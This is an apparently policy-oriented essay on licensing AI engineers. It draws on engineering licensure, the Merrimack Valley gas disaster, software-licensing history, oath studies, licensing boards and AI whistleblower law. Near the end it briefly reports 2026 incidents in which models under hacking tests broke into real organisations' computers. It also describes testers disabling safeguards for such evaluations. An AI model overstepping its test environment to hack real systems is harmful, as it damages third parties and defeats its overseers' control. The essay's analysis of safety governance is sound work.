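American states issue engineering licences under similar rules. According to the NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018), a candidate must earn a four-year degree from an accredited engineering course, pass an exam on the fundamentals of engineering, complete four years of progressively harder work under a licensed engineer, and pass a second exam on professional practice. Pass rates differ between states. *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) found that about 40 per cent of candidates passed in California in a typical year, compared with well over 80 per cent in Idaho.

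A licensed engineer stamps plans with a personal seal to show that they are accurate and complete. Roads, tunnels, dams and the structures of buildings need sealed plans. The engineer who seals them must have been in responsible charge, which means directing the work, keeping control over other people's engineering decisions and taking personal responsibility for the result. An engineer who stamps a stranger's finished drawings breaks this rule. A code of ethics also requires licensed engineers to put public safety first and to work only within their competence.

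Most engineers never seal anything, because the industrial exemption lets employees of manufacturers and other firms do engineering work without a licence. Boykin's 2019 article in the magazine of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) lists five exempt groups: in-house engineers at businesses, employees of public utilities, federal employees, state employees, and anyone whose work a licensed engineer supervises. The last group is the least worrying, since a licensed engineer is still responsible for the work. Boykin also cites an NSPE task force which concluded that unlicensed engineers do the overwhelming majority of engineering.

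The exemption goes back to the early days of licensing. Wyoming passed the first law in 1907, after engineers there complained that unqualified water speculators were calling themselves engineers. As other states considered similar laws, employers opposed strict rules. Hur and colleagues explain that employers accepted licensing on condition that they could still use unlicensed people for most tasks. The share of engineers with a licence varies by specialty. In 2012 it was about 31 per cent for civil engineers, but only about 9 per cent for electrical and industrial engineers.

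The usual defence of the exemption is that a company has to pay for accidents and recalls, so it has its own reasons to check its employees' work. A family who hires a consulting engineer to design a house has less protection. The defence is weaker when an accident could cause more damage than the company could pay for, or when the company has no good way to check the work.

### The Merrimack Valley explosions

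In September 2018 a gas company that relied on the exemption caused fires and explosions in the Merrimack Valley, north of Boston. Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of the energy company NiSource, was replacing a cast-iron gas main with a plastic one. The disaster damaged 131 buildings, killed an 18-year-old man and sent 22 people to hospital. The authorities asked more than 50,000 people to leave their homes.

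The NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) explains how the accident happened. Gas arrived at about 75 pounds per square inch, and 14 regulator stations reduced it to about half a pound for the local low-pressure network that supplied people's homes. The houses had no regulators of their own, so they depended entirely on the stations.

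Each station had two regulators, one as a backup for the other. Each had a sensing line, a small pipe that measured the pressure in the main. If the pressure fell, the regulators opened further to let in more gas. This works only while the sensing lines are attached to a main that the regulators supply. Otherwise, when the measured pressure falls, adding gas doesn't raise it, so the regulators keep adding more however high the pressure in the network rises.

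At the Winthrop Avenue station, both sensing lines were attached to the old cast-iron main. Columbia Gas should have moved them to the plastic main before disconnecting the old one, but the work instructions left this step out. Shortly before 4 p.m. on 13 September, a crew half a mile from the station closed the valves between the two mains and cut the pipe that joined them. Pressure in the disconnected main fell. The regulator and its backup were both sensing pressure there, so both opened fully and sent high-pressure gas into the network.

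Within minutes, pilot lights and stoves were starting fires in three towns. Alarms sounded at a monitoring centre in Ohio, but the staff there could only watch the pressure and phone a technician. A technician reached the station and cut off the gas at about 4.30 p.m. Nearly an hour later, the pressure at one house was still about five times the normal level.

The error was in the engineering plans. The crew had the right training and had followed their instructions exactly.

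### Who approved the plans

A field engineer with about a year's experience took on the project in 2015. He had a degree in mechanical engineering and had passed the first licensing exam, but had not worked long enough to take the second. His training had covered sensing lines, but he told the investigators that he didn't normally include them in a plan unless the project involved replacing a regulator station.

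Three managers, two of them licensed engineers, reviewed his work, and all three said they had not checked each step. One of the licensed engineers said he did not "look at every single step of the process" on every project. The other licensed engineer, the director of field engineering, approved projects costing over $1 million and left the details to the people below him. Neither was in responsible charge, and the law did not require either to seal the plans.

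The company's engineering and construction departments also reviewed the plans together, and signed the forms three times between March 2016 and December 2017. The department that maintained the regulators and sensing lines did not take part, because its signature was optional and the field engineer had to decide whether its advice was needed.

The sensing lines would have been hard to find in the company's records. They did not appear in its digital maps or in the drawings that the field engineer used. Information about them was spread across six other sets of records, including old paper maps and books that technicians carried in their vehicles. A supervisor in the department responsible for the lines told the investigators that colleagues often asked for help locating them, but "we don't know where they are".

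Even so, several people knew that the lines had to be moved. In October 2016 the construction leader mentioned it in an email to the regulator department. He signed all three review forms and never objected that the plans omitted the step. A contract inspector said he and the construction leader had discussed the problem and agreed to return to it later. Work then stopped for more than a year because of the city's restrictions on digging, and by the time it resumed, nearly all the project's staff had changed. The field engineer said he had also asked the regulator department about the lines and had come away believing he didn't need to do anything.

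NiSource partly blamed the delay. The NTSB disagreed, because the written plans had never included the missing step and would have caused the same accident two years earlier. It named "weak engineering management" as the probable cause and the network's inadequate protection against high pressure as a contributing factor.

### Would a seal have caught the error?

Two months after the explosions, the NTSB judged that a review by every department, together with a licensed engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission. This is plausible, because a manager who had to put his own licence at risk would have had a reason to read every step, and one who had worked with gas pipes for decades might well have asked about the sensing lines. The field engineer knew too little about those lines to realise how dangerous the plan was.

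But the judgement combines two remedies, and the first, a review by the regulator department, might have been enough by itself. The people there who looked after the sensing lines would have seen that the company was about to disconnect the main those lines were attached to. The final report's formal finding about licensing is also weaker than the earlier judgement, because it is only that a seal would show that an accredited person with the necessary skills had approved the plans.

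Extra signatures help most when the reviewers are likely to notice different things. Suppose each reviewer independently has an even chance of missing an error. Three reviewers would all miss it one time in eight, and a fourth would reduce this to one in 16. But at Columbia Gas the reviewers all looked at the same package, which did not show the sensing lines. A fourth reviewer with the same documents would probably have missed them too, so a seal would have helped only if it had led someone to look beyond the package.

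Knowledge and a signature were also not enough, since the construction leader had both and still let the plans through. He might have acted differently if he had been personally responsible for the whole plan, which is the best argument for responsible charge. But the engineers responsible for the Kansas City hotel walkway were licensed and still failed to check the fatal design change.

The missing records and weak review therefore seem to have been more important causes than the missing seal. The accident also shows that employing licensed engineers achieves little by itself. Columbia Gas had two in the chain of approval, but their licences gave them no particular duty on this project. A similar law that required frontier AI developers to employ licensed engineers, without saying what those engineers had to check, could fail in the same way.

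Other precautions did not depend on anyone remembering the sensing lines. The NTSB found that a formal risk assessment, in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and what would follow, would have identified the danger. Columbia Gas could also have fitted valves that shut automatically when the pressure rises too far, or stationed a technician at the regulators during the work. Some witnesses said the company used to station a technician there, but NiSource denied it. An almost identical accident had happened in El Paso in 1977. The Merrimack Valley network still met every federal rule on protection against high pressure, so a licensed engineer who followed those rules could have approved its design in good conscience.

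### The new law and the gas industry's objections

In November 2018 the NTSB asked Massachusetts to end its engineer-licensing exemption for public utilities. The governor introduced a bill within a week and signed it on 31 December. The law requires a licensed engineer's seal on any gas company plans for work that "could pose a material risk to public safety". ACEC/MA, an association of engineering firms, noted that bills rarely pass so quickly and that no other association had testified at the public hearing.

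Engineers' organisations had also influenced the recommendation. According to NSPE's *Federal Safety Agency Challenges License Exemptions* (2020), the investigators asked the society for information and received reports, an explanation of licensing and its position statement against exemptions. NSPE's members would get more work if the exemption ended. That does not make the recommendation wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence beyond the investigators' opinion, especially as the law passed nine months before they finished their report.

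In September 2019 the NTSB extended the recommendation to every state with a similar exemption. According to the construction magazine ENR (2019), the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, complained that every state required a licence to cut hair, but 31 (later corrected to 34) let people design gas systems without a licence or even an engineering degree. His comparison could equally be used to argue against licensing hairdressers.

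The gas industry accepted that qualified people should check dangerous work, but disputed who counted as qualified and which work was dangerous. Massachusetts regulators proposed requiring a licensed engineer's approval for 14 activities. The American Gas Association (AGA) thought the list was too broad and wanted companies to be able to propose alternatives based on their knowledge of their own networks. APGA, which represents publicly owned gas utilities, objected that a licence is not the only way to verify someone's knowledge and skills.

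This second objection fits the accident. The regulator department had two technicians in the area with more than 45 years' experience between them, and staff like them knew more about sensing lines than the licensed managers who approved the plans. An engineering licence covers so many fields that a holder who specialises in bridges may know nothing about gas. Massachusetts' *220 CMR 105.00*, the regulation that implements the law, partly addresses this by requiring an engineer with "sufficient knowledge" of gas facilities. State regulators completed it in September 2021, just over three years after the explosions.

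The companies also warned of delays. NiSource told the investigators that sealing every routine job would take too long, and decided to require seals only for complex ones, such as projects that change the pressure or need a temporary bypass. The South Union Street job would have needed a seal because it used such a bypass. The Northeast Gas Association (2023) told the state's regulators that review by licensed engineers had made construction work take longer to design. Such delays can do harm, since old cast-iron pipes can leak until they are replaced. But a review that took no extra time would probably be as superficial as those that missed the sensing lines.

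NiSource made other changes at about the same time. It located and mapped the sensing lines at all 2,072 of its low-pressure regulator installations, required every relevant department to review plans, and began installing automatic pressure controls. If it has fewer accidents in future, nobody will be able to tell how much of the improvement came from the engineers' seals.

The national response was weaker. A committee text by the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) would have required a licensed engineer to approve the plans for every gas distribution project before construction. The law Congress passed in 2020 also let other employees with the necessary knowledge and experience approve the plans. According to PHMSA (2026), the federal pipeline regulator, the gas distribution rule that would carry out several parts of that law was still unfinished in August 2026.

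### Do engineering licences reduce accidents?

No published study appears to have measured whether engineering licences reduce accidents. The NTSB cited none when it called for an end to the exemption. *After Tragedy, Calls To End License Exemption* (Hamilton, 2019) makes NSPE's case more modestly and concedes that licensed engineers also make mistakes and that licensing will not prevent every accident. It compares a licence to a seat belt, which doesn't guarantee safety but gives people the best chance of it. But crash tests and accident records show that seat belts work, and there is no equivalent evidence for engineers' seals.

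The main economic study of engineering licences looked at pay and working hours instead. Hur and colleagues scored each state on how hard it was to get a licence, based on its education, experience and exam requirements. They used census survey data from 2001 to 2012 to compare civil, electrical and industrial engineers in the strictest states with those elsewhere. If strict rules kept many people out, those who remained should have earned more and perhaps worked longer.

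The effects were small and mostly disappeared after the researchers accounted for other differences:

| | Simple comparison | After adjusting for workers' characteristics, state and year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hourly pay in the strictest states | +2.4% | +0.7%, not significant |
| Weekly hours in the strictest states | +1.0% | +0.9%, not significant |

The adjusted estimate for pay is consistent with anything from a fall of about 2.5 per cent to a rise of about 4 per cent. The study also compared state laws, not individuals with and without licences, so averaging could have masked a large benefit for the minority who had one.

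A separate analysis does not fit this pattern. It found that engineers' pay, after adjustment, was about 10 per cent lower in states that required the professional exam than in other states, a statistically significant difference. Such a large effect would be surprising, because most engineers never take the exam. Only Ohio and Arkansas changed their rules during the period, so anything else that affected engineers' pay in those two states could explain the result.

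We would expect small effects from a licence that most engineers can avoid. If companies can hire unlicensed people for nearly any task, stricter rules for licence holders will hardly affect pay, and may hardly affect safety either. The study therefore suggests that a licence with broad exemptions would cost little, but it is a poor guide to a compulsory AI licence, which could restrict the supply of engineers much more.

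To study accidents directly, researchers could compare gas companies' accidental pressure rises before and after a state ended its exemption, using states that kept it as a comparison group. NiSource had four such pressure rises in the 15 years before the Merrimack Valley accident. If other American gas companies had them at the same rate per customer, there would be about five a year nationally. By the calculation used for electricians, researchers need about 70 accidents to detect even a halving of the rate, so they would have to wait roughly 15 years. Studying errors in plans would be quicker. A second team could check a random sample of sealed and unsealed plans and count the dangerous omissions in each.

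### Texas and the case against licensing software engineers

In 1998 Texas became the first American state to license software engineers. The state had no software engineering exam, so it licensed experienced engineers without one. Licensing was unpopular with practitioners, according to *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, opposed it as "premature" and unlikely to make software better or more reliable.

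John Knight and Nancy Leveson, two computer scientists who specialised in safety, argued against licensing in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002). Leveson knew how dangerous bad software could be from investigating the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. But she and Knight doubted that a licence would reduce the danger.

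One of their objections was that the existing licence did not suit software engineers. Its exam on the fundamentals of engineering tested subjects such as thermodynamics and the strength of materials, which many excellent programmers had never studied. The exam would have excluded some of them for reasons unrelated to the safety of their software. A purpose-built exam could avoid this problem, although the Texas teaching exam shows that examiners sometimes test the wrong things.

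Their other main objection was that experts did not agree on what a safe software engineer needed to know. Civil engineers can calculate the load on a beam and add a margin of safety, but there is no comparable calculation for software, where a single wrong character in millions of lines of code can cause a failure. Without established methods to test, a licensing exam might give employers and the public false confidence in people who passed it but were not competent to build safety-critical systems.

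David Parnas, a pioneer of software engineering who worked in Canada, took the opposite view. He argued that a useful core of knowledge already existed, and that people who write software that lives depend on should meet the same standards as other engineers. He had a point about minimum standards, because an exam can exclude people who don't know how to test a program even if experts disagree about more advanced methods. But this is a better argument for a basic exam for safety-critical work than for licensing everyone who writes software.

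### The exam that few people took

In 2013 the national council that writes American engineering exams introduced one for software engineers. It withdrew the exam in April 2019. Only 81 people had taken it in five sittings, though the country had well over a million software developers.

Few developers had any reason to take the exam. Software companies could use the industrial exemption, so a license didn't let their employees do anything they couldn't already do. Hadley mentions the broad exemptions even in Texas, weak enforcement, and the lack of interest in other states. Candidates also needed experience under a licensed engineer, which was hard to get because the field had so few.

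The exam attracted only 81 candidates, too few to show whether those who passed wrote safer programs. The low demand does not show that it was a bad test of software engineers. A compulsory licence would not have lacked candidates, though it might have had other problems.

Canadian provinces generally reserve the title "engineer" for licence holders, and Alberta's engineering regulator tried to stop technology companies from calling unlicensed staff "software engineers". Company leaders complained to the province's premier in 2022 that the rule made it harder to recruit, since the title is standard elsewhere. In 2023 a judge refused to grant the regulator an order against one company, finding no harm to the public that would justify it. The provincial government then changed the law to let people in technology use the title.

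This dispute was only about a title. The regulator wasn't trying to prove that licensed people wrote safer software, and a programmer could have done the same work under the title "developer". A licence for AI engineers would have to define the work itself, because if it protected only the title, frontier AI developers could comply by renaming jobs. Many already call their technical staff "researchers" or "members of technical staff".

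### Which problems would recur with AI

Hadley concludes from the history of software engineering that licensing AI developers is not promising. The warning is reasonable, but some of the reasons licensing failed for software engineers matter more for AI than others.

The lack of demand would not recur if governments made the licence compulsory for work on frontier models and enforced it, which should be feasible with so few companies to inspect. But an exemption for in-house engineers would undo the law almost completely, because nearly everyone who trains a frontier model works for the company that owns it. Employers obtained such an exemption from engineering licences a century ago, and AI companies would have a strong incentive to ask for one too.

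A new profession would again lack licensed people to supervise its first candidates. Texas dealt with this by admitting experienced engineers without an exam. For AI, this would mean licensing the people who already build frontier models, so at first the law would exclude almost none of the people whose work worries its supporters. The authorities could instead require existing staff to take a short course and pass a basic test, which would let the industry keep working while the profession trained its first supervisors.

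Knight and Leveson's objection about knowledge is the most serious, and it applies more strongly to AI than it did to software in 2002. A conventional program consists of instructions that an engineer can read. The individual rules inside a large AI model develop during training without anyone writing them, and researchers can explain only some of what happens there. An exam could still test engineers on the well-understood precautions, but not on how to prove that a powerful model is safe.

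The records an AI engineer needs before signing would be incomplete for the same reason. In the Merrimack Valley, the information about the sensing lines existed, though it was filed in the wrong place, and a determined engineer in responsible charge could have found it. An AI company can keep good records of its training data, test results and security settings, and a sign-off rule might encourage it to do so. But if no test reveals a dangerous tendency, the engineer who signs will have no record of it to find.

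## Duty, refusal and discipline

An engineer who finds a danger must also be willing to stop the work. The third premise is that a licence would make this more likely, because engineers would owe the public a duty that an employer could not override, and a board would punish those who ignored it. The evidence is mixed. Oaths have had some effect in banking and accountancy, but American licensing boards are often too slow and lenient for the threat of losing a licence to be much of a deterrent.

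### The refusal game

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, imagine a company whose hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Making the tool fairer might make it perform worse, so managers may ignore or threaten to replace a developer who complains. A developer who refuses to continue loses the job without stopping the tool, because somebody else finishes it.

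One proposal is a compulsory licence, with a code of ethics, for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI systems. A company that fired an engineer for obeying the code could hire only replacements bound by the same code. Careful companies wouldn't lose business to careless rivals, because those rivals couldn't find willing staff either.

Strümke and colleagues give no payoffs, but a small game with invented ones shows what their argument requires. An engineer gains 10 points from keeping the job, loses 3 to guilt from doing unsafe work and, as a member of the public, loses 2 if anyone does the work. Under a licence, the board strikes off a proportion p of the engineers who do unsafe work, and each engineer struck off loses a career worth 40 points.

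| What happens | Engineer's payoff without a licence | Engineer's payoff with a licence |
|---|---:|---:|
| The engineer does the work | 5 | 5 − 40p |
| The engineer refuses and a replacement does it | −2 | −2 |
| The engineer refuses and nobody else will do it | 10 | 10 |

Without a licence, the engineer does better by refusing only if the chance that the company finds a willing replacement is below about 42 per cent. That is unlikely, because the company needs only one person to agree. If it can ask ten people, each with a 90 per cent chance of refusing, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will accept. Applicants also have less reason to refuse than the engineer. They have no job to keep, so they get 5 points for accepting and at most 0 for refusing.

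With a licence, the engineer's choice depends on p, the share of engineers doing unsafe work whom the board strikes off. If p is above 17.5 per cent, doing the work is worth less than −2, and refusing is better even for an engineer who expects to be replaced. Applicants face the same threat, so the company finds nobody to do the work. But if an engineer who loses the licence can easily find other well-paid work, the loss might be worth 10 points instead of 40. The board would then have to strike off more than 70 per cent to make refusing the better choice.

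The argument also depends on every possible replacement needing the licence. A company could move the work to an office in a country that doesn't require one, or give it to AI agents, which have no careers to lose.

Finally, a duty to refuse unsafe work depends on engineers agreeing about what is unsafe. Discrimination in a hiring tool is fairly easy to measure, but competent engineers may honestly disagree about whether a new model is too dangerous to release. If one engineer refuses, the company can give the job to another who thinks the model is safe and so breaks no rule by doing it.

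Strümke and colleagues concede that professional codes might achieve less than they hope. They say that medicine's code lets doctors refuse unethical work without fear of repercussions, though not in every case, but they do not test this claim. An American court case shows how limited the protection can be. In 1975 Grace Pierce, a doctor at the drug company Ortho, refused to continue developing a liquid diarrhoea medicine because it contained a lot of saccharin, which some scientists suspected of causing cancer. The company took her off the project, and she resigned. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a professional code can sometimes protect an employee who refuses to violate it. But it ruled against Pierce because the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid the research and the dispute was a difference of medical opinion. Many disputes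 about the safety of AI models would likewise be differences of expert opinion.

### Do codes and oaths change behaviour?

The ACM, the computing society that opposed licensing software engineers, already publishes a code of ethics for programmers. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as its lead developer. They told about half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM's code, and showed them a short version. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 difficult situations, and the code made no statistically significant difference in any of them.

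One of the situations resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics said they would write software to evade the test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it. With groups this small, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect on a single question only if the gap between them was at least about 27 percentage points, so it may have missed a moderate benefit from the code.

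Knowing about a real case may help more than reading general principles. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The 19 may already have been more interested in ethics, since the researchers did not choose at random who knew about the scandal. Still, the result fits Mittelstadt's complaint that the ACM's code is short, theoretical and lacking in specific rules of behaviour.

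The participants also had no job or licence to lose. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on a code alone, but it offers little evidence about a code that a board enforces. According to McNamara and colleagues, engineers at Volkswagen raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities. They seem to have known that the software was wrong, so they would not have learned anything new from a code.

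Bankers in the Netherlands have a stronger obligation. Since 2015 they have had to swear an oath to put customers' interests at the centre of their work, and they can face sanctions for breaking the rules that go with it. For *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent 51 people posing as customers to 201 branches of two banks. Each asked about an €8,000 loan to buy a car, but mentioned having €12,000 in savings and no plans for the money. Paying from savings would have left €4,000, slightly more than the emergency reserve that a Dutch budgeting institute recommends, so the loan would have benefited the bank at the customer's expense.

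At a third of the branches, the customer began by asking the adviser what the oath was for. At another third, the customer asked how the bank protected its clients' interests, without mentioning the oath. The remaining customers asked neither question.

| Customer's opening question | Advisers who favoured the loan |
|---|---:|
| None | 46.3% |
| How the bank protects clients | 35.8% |
| What the oath is for | 29.9% |

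Only the question about the oath had a statistically significant effect, but the estimate is imprecise. A simple calculation from the 67 visits in each group gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction of between almost zero and about 33 percentage points. A customer who asks about the oath may also seem more likely to complain, which could have made advisers more careful.

All the advisers had already sworn the oath, so the experiment shows the effect of a reminder, not of the oath itself. Without a reminder, nearly half recommended the worse option, even though Dutch advisers may not earn commission on loans. Engineers at frontier AI developers can have far more at stake, including valuable shares, when they disagree with a manager. A licensing board could build reminders into the work, for example by printing the engineer's duties on the form used to approve a model's release.

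In 2016 the Netherlands began to require everyone with a professional accounting degree, including company executives, to swear an oath. *When Executives Pledge Integrity* (Heese, Pérez Cavazos and Peter, 2023) tested the oath itself, using difference-in-differences to compare these executives' companies with companies whose executives had other degrees. *Financial Integrity Oaths Reduce Corporate Corruption* (Rady School of Management, 2023) reports that 84 chief financial officers and 40 chief executives at 120 companies had to swear the oath, and that the comparison group had 717 companies.

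Companies whose chief financial officer had sworn the oath made less use of accounting choices that flatter profits. About 80 per cent of them reduced this use by more than a fifth, and they did not boost profits instead by cutting useful spending such as maintenance. Companies where only the chief executive had sworn did not improve. In *Can Integrity Pledges Improve Financial Reporting?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), the researchers explain that chief executives are not usually in charge of financial reporting. They also warn that they had only three years of data after the law and that their method assumes the two groups of companies were otherwise similar.

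The oath result is the best evidence that a professional duty can change behaviour, particularly because the oath introduced no new legal penalties. But a chief financial officer has authority over the accounts, whereas most AI engineers control only a small part of a model. The result therefore supports placing a duty on the person who approves a release, as an engineer's seal does, more than on every member of the team.

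Laboratory research also finds modest benefits from oaths. IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* describes an experiment in which 21,500 people in Britain and the United States played a game for money and could cheat on their taxes. The 21 oaths tested raised compliance by about four percentage points on average. But the players decided immediately after taking the oath, while an engineer might swear one years before facing a difficult choice.

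### How boards discipline licence holders

An oath relies on conscience, while a licence is also supposed to deter misconduct through the fear of losing it. That fear depends on the board being willing to take licences away. In *The Licensing Racket* (2025), Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, draws on hundreds of hours of interviews with board members and applicants. She concludes that American boards protect their professions from competition while often overlooking unethical behaviour.

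In one of her cases, Tennessee's medical board put a doctor on probation in 2014 after he had faced criminal charges for dealing prescription drugs from his home. While on probation, he sold more prescriptions, forging another doctor's signature on some of them, and pleaded guilty to two federal crimes. In 2019 the board let him practise again. The member who led the discussion told his colleagues that he had seen "someone who has a good heart". He was on his second day in the job and had received two hours' training, none of it about how to choose a penalty.

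The case was not a rare mistake. In *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, Allensworth and Gallagher (2025) examined the Tennessee board's decisions from 2016 to 2020. In 79 cases the board found that a doctor had prescribed controlled drugs improperly, and it let 52 of those doctors continue to practise. Nationally, a doctor who has paid out on ten malpractice claims has only a one-in-three chance of being disciplined by a board. A payout does not prove misconduct, but ten should at least prompt an investigation. Leniency also has consequences, since 48 per cent of lawyers who were disciplined but not disbarred offended again.

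Britain's system for doctors is stricter. A separate tribunal decides serious cases, usually with a panel of one doctor, one lawyer and one other member of the public, who must follow published guidance on penalties. Allensworth and Gallagher found that 88 per cent of the tribunal's decisions in 2019 and 2020 stopped the doctor from practising, at least temporarily, compared with 56 per cent in Tennessee. The gap is partly due to British officials dealing with minor cases before they reach the tribunal. But it was nearly as large for serious offences, at 95 per cent in Britain and 67 per cent in Tennessee for sexual misconduct, and 89 and 63 per cent for fraud. Licensing therefore doesn't have to result in lenient discipline.

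Mild penalties can also move dangerous practitioners to other jobs instead of stopping them. The Practice's *The Fallen Professional* (2026), an extract from Allensworth's book, explains that good hospitals and private insurers often reject doctors with a disciplinary record, who then find work treating people with little choice of doctor. One in five doctors in Georgia's public prisons has a record of serious discipline, eight times the rate for all doctors in the state. Similarly, an AI engineer on probation might leave a cautious company for one that cared less about safety.

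### Boards run by competitors

Practitioners fill most of the seats on licensing boards, so board members often regulate their own competitors. The United States had 1,790 licensing boards when Allensworth studied them in *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017). Health professionals hold a majority on every state's medical board except Rhode Island's, according to Allensworth and Gallagher. Allensworth says in Legal Talk Network's *The Licensing Racket Takes Aim at Professional Licensing in America* (2025) that lawyers have even more control over their own discipline.

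The US Supreme Court considered the problem in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Dentists in North Carolina had been losing business to cheaper teeth-whitening services in shopping centres and salons. The state's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, sent letters ordering the services to stop, and many did. The board argued that it was part of the state and so exempt from competition law. The court ruled instead that a board controlled by practising members of the profession is exempt only if the state actively supervises it.

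An AI board could face the same accusation. If employees of a few frontier developers held most of the seats, they could declare a rival's practice, such as publishing a model for anyone to download, unsafe. They might be right, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they had acted for the public or for their employers. The ruling gives a state a reason to supervise its boards, but it does not make the boards stricter with the people they license.

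Sharma hopes to solve this problem by giving seats to the public and to engineers who no longer practise. Evidence from medicine suggests that members of the public may not be enough. *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, by Law and Hansen, compared American medical boards between 1993 and 2003. Boards with more members, more staff and greater independence from state government disciplined doctors more often, but public oversight seemed to make no difference. Members of the public on American boards are usually unpaid and know little about regulation, whereas Britain trains and pays its panel members.

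### The boards' defence

Boards reply that they often don't hear about misconduct. They rely mainly on complaints, and they have told their national federation that hospitals regularly ignore the duty to report dangerous doctors or send reports too brief to use. In Texas, a surgeon maimed or killed dozens of patients over 14 months while one hospital after another simply asked him to leave. Boards also have too few investigators, and Law and Hansen's finding about staff supports the boards' claim that money would help.

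Licensing boards also have legal and practical reasons to be cautious about discipline. American courts treat a licence as a kind of property, so a board must give the accused notice and a hearing before taking it away. Allensworth accepts that even a mild public penalty can ruin a career. Some doctors break the rules because of a treatable addiction, and their patients may struggle to find another doctor. Board members also argue that only fellow professionals can tell a reasonable risk from a careless one.

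These are good explanations for why boards miss cases and handle them slowly, but they are less convincing when a board has established serious misconduct and still lets the person practise, as in most of Tennessee's prescribing cases.

An AI board would probably have even more trouble getting information. A patient usually knows when an operation has gone wrong, but the evidence that an engineer ignored a failed safety test would be in the company's private records. Suppose the board learned of half of all unsafe acts, could prove every one, and was as strict as Tennessee's board was with doctors who prescribed improperly. It would strike off about 17 per cent of offenders, just under the 17.5 per cent needed in the refusal game. If it learned of only one unsafe act in five, the figure would be 7 per cent. The payoffs in the game are invented, but a board on the usual American model would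 need better information and harsher penalties before engineers had much to fear from it.

### Whistleblower law

People inside AI companies are the most likely source of that information, and they need protection whether or not they have a licence. The main American law written for them is California's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) puts the threshold for such a risk at 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in losses.

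The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who noticed a danger while training a model might not qualify. A task force convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. But according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, legislators bargained with the industry in the last weeks before the vote, and the final version makes it hard to qualify.

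Few companies count as frontier developers under SB 53, because the law applies only to those that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. In January 2026, only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to have done so, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

Other employees in California have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct or refuse to take part in it. If legislators prohibited a dangerous practice, such as testing a model's hacking skills on a computer connected to the internet, this law would protect engineers who refused to do it, even without a licence. It doesn't protect them when a practice is dangerous but legal.

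The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would go further. It would cover employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" threat to national security or to public health or safety. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* calls this the bill's defining feature, because many of the most serious risks from frontier AI are not yet illegal. Under such a law, someone in Pierce's position could report a danger even if colleagues disagreed about it and the profession had no rule against the practice. They would still need good grounds for thinking the danger was substantial.

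The bill had not passed by July 2026, when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues suggested amendments in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). They warn that the bill might not protect outside evaluators that a company hires to test its models, or employees who report violations of state AI laws. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would also protect people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent.

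A whistleblower can alert someone with the power to stop a project, whereas an engineer who refuses to take part may only delay it. But whistleblower laws usually help only after the employer has retaliated, and a legal case can take years. These laws also do not require employees to report anything. A licence could make reporting a duty, so that engineers who stayed silent about a serious danger would risk their careers. Hospitals' failure to report bad doctors shows that such a duty is easy to ignore unless somebody checks. Legislators could also impose this duty directly on everyone who works at a frontier developer, including managers and security staff, whom a licence for engineers would not cover.

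## Would a licence act on the causes of harm at frontier AI companies?

A duty to refuse or report unsafe work helps only if engineers control what makes the work unsafe. This fourth premise holds for only some causes of harm at frontier AI developers. A licence could reduce careless mistakes, such as leaving a dangerous test connected to the internet. It could do much less about model behaviour that nobody can yet predict, or about executives' decisions to train and release models.

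Harm can arise in five ways, and each part of a licence acts on some of them better than on others:

| Cause of harm | Screening | Training | Sign-off | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People don't follow known good practice | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the board finds out |
| Nobody yet knows how to prevent the harm | No | No | Only by stopping the work | No |
| The company sets an unsafe schedule or releases a model too early | No | No | If the engineer can really refuse | Only of engineers, not executives |
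| AI agents do the work badly | No | Somewhat | If people have time to check | Only of the people in charge |
| Outsiders misuse the model | No | Somewhat | Somewhat | No |

These causes often combine. In 2026 several models under test broke into real organisations' computers, partly because people had set up the tests badly and partly because of how the models behaved.

### The test incidents of 2026

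Developers test whether their models can hack into computers to learn how dangerous the models would be if misused. In a common exercise, testers hide data in a simulated network and ask the model to retrieve it. They usually switch off the safeguards that stop customers from using the model for hacking, to measure everything it can do.

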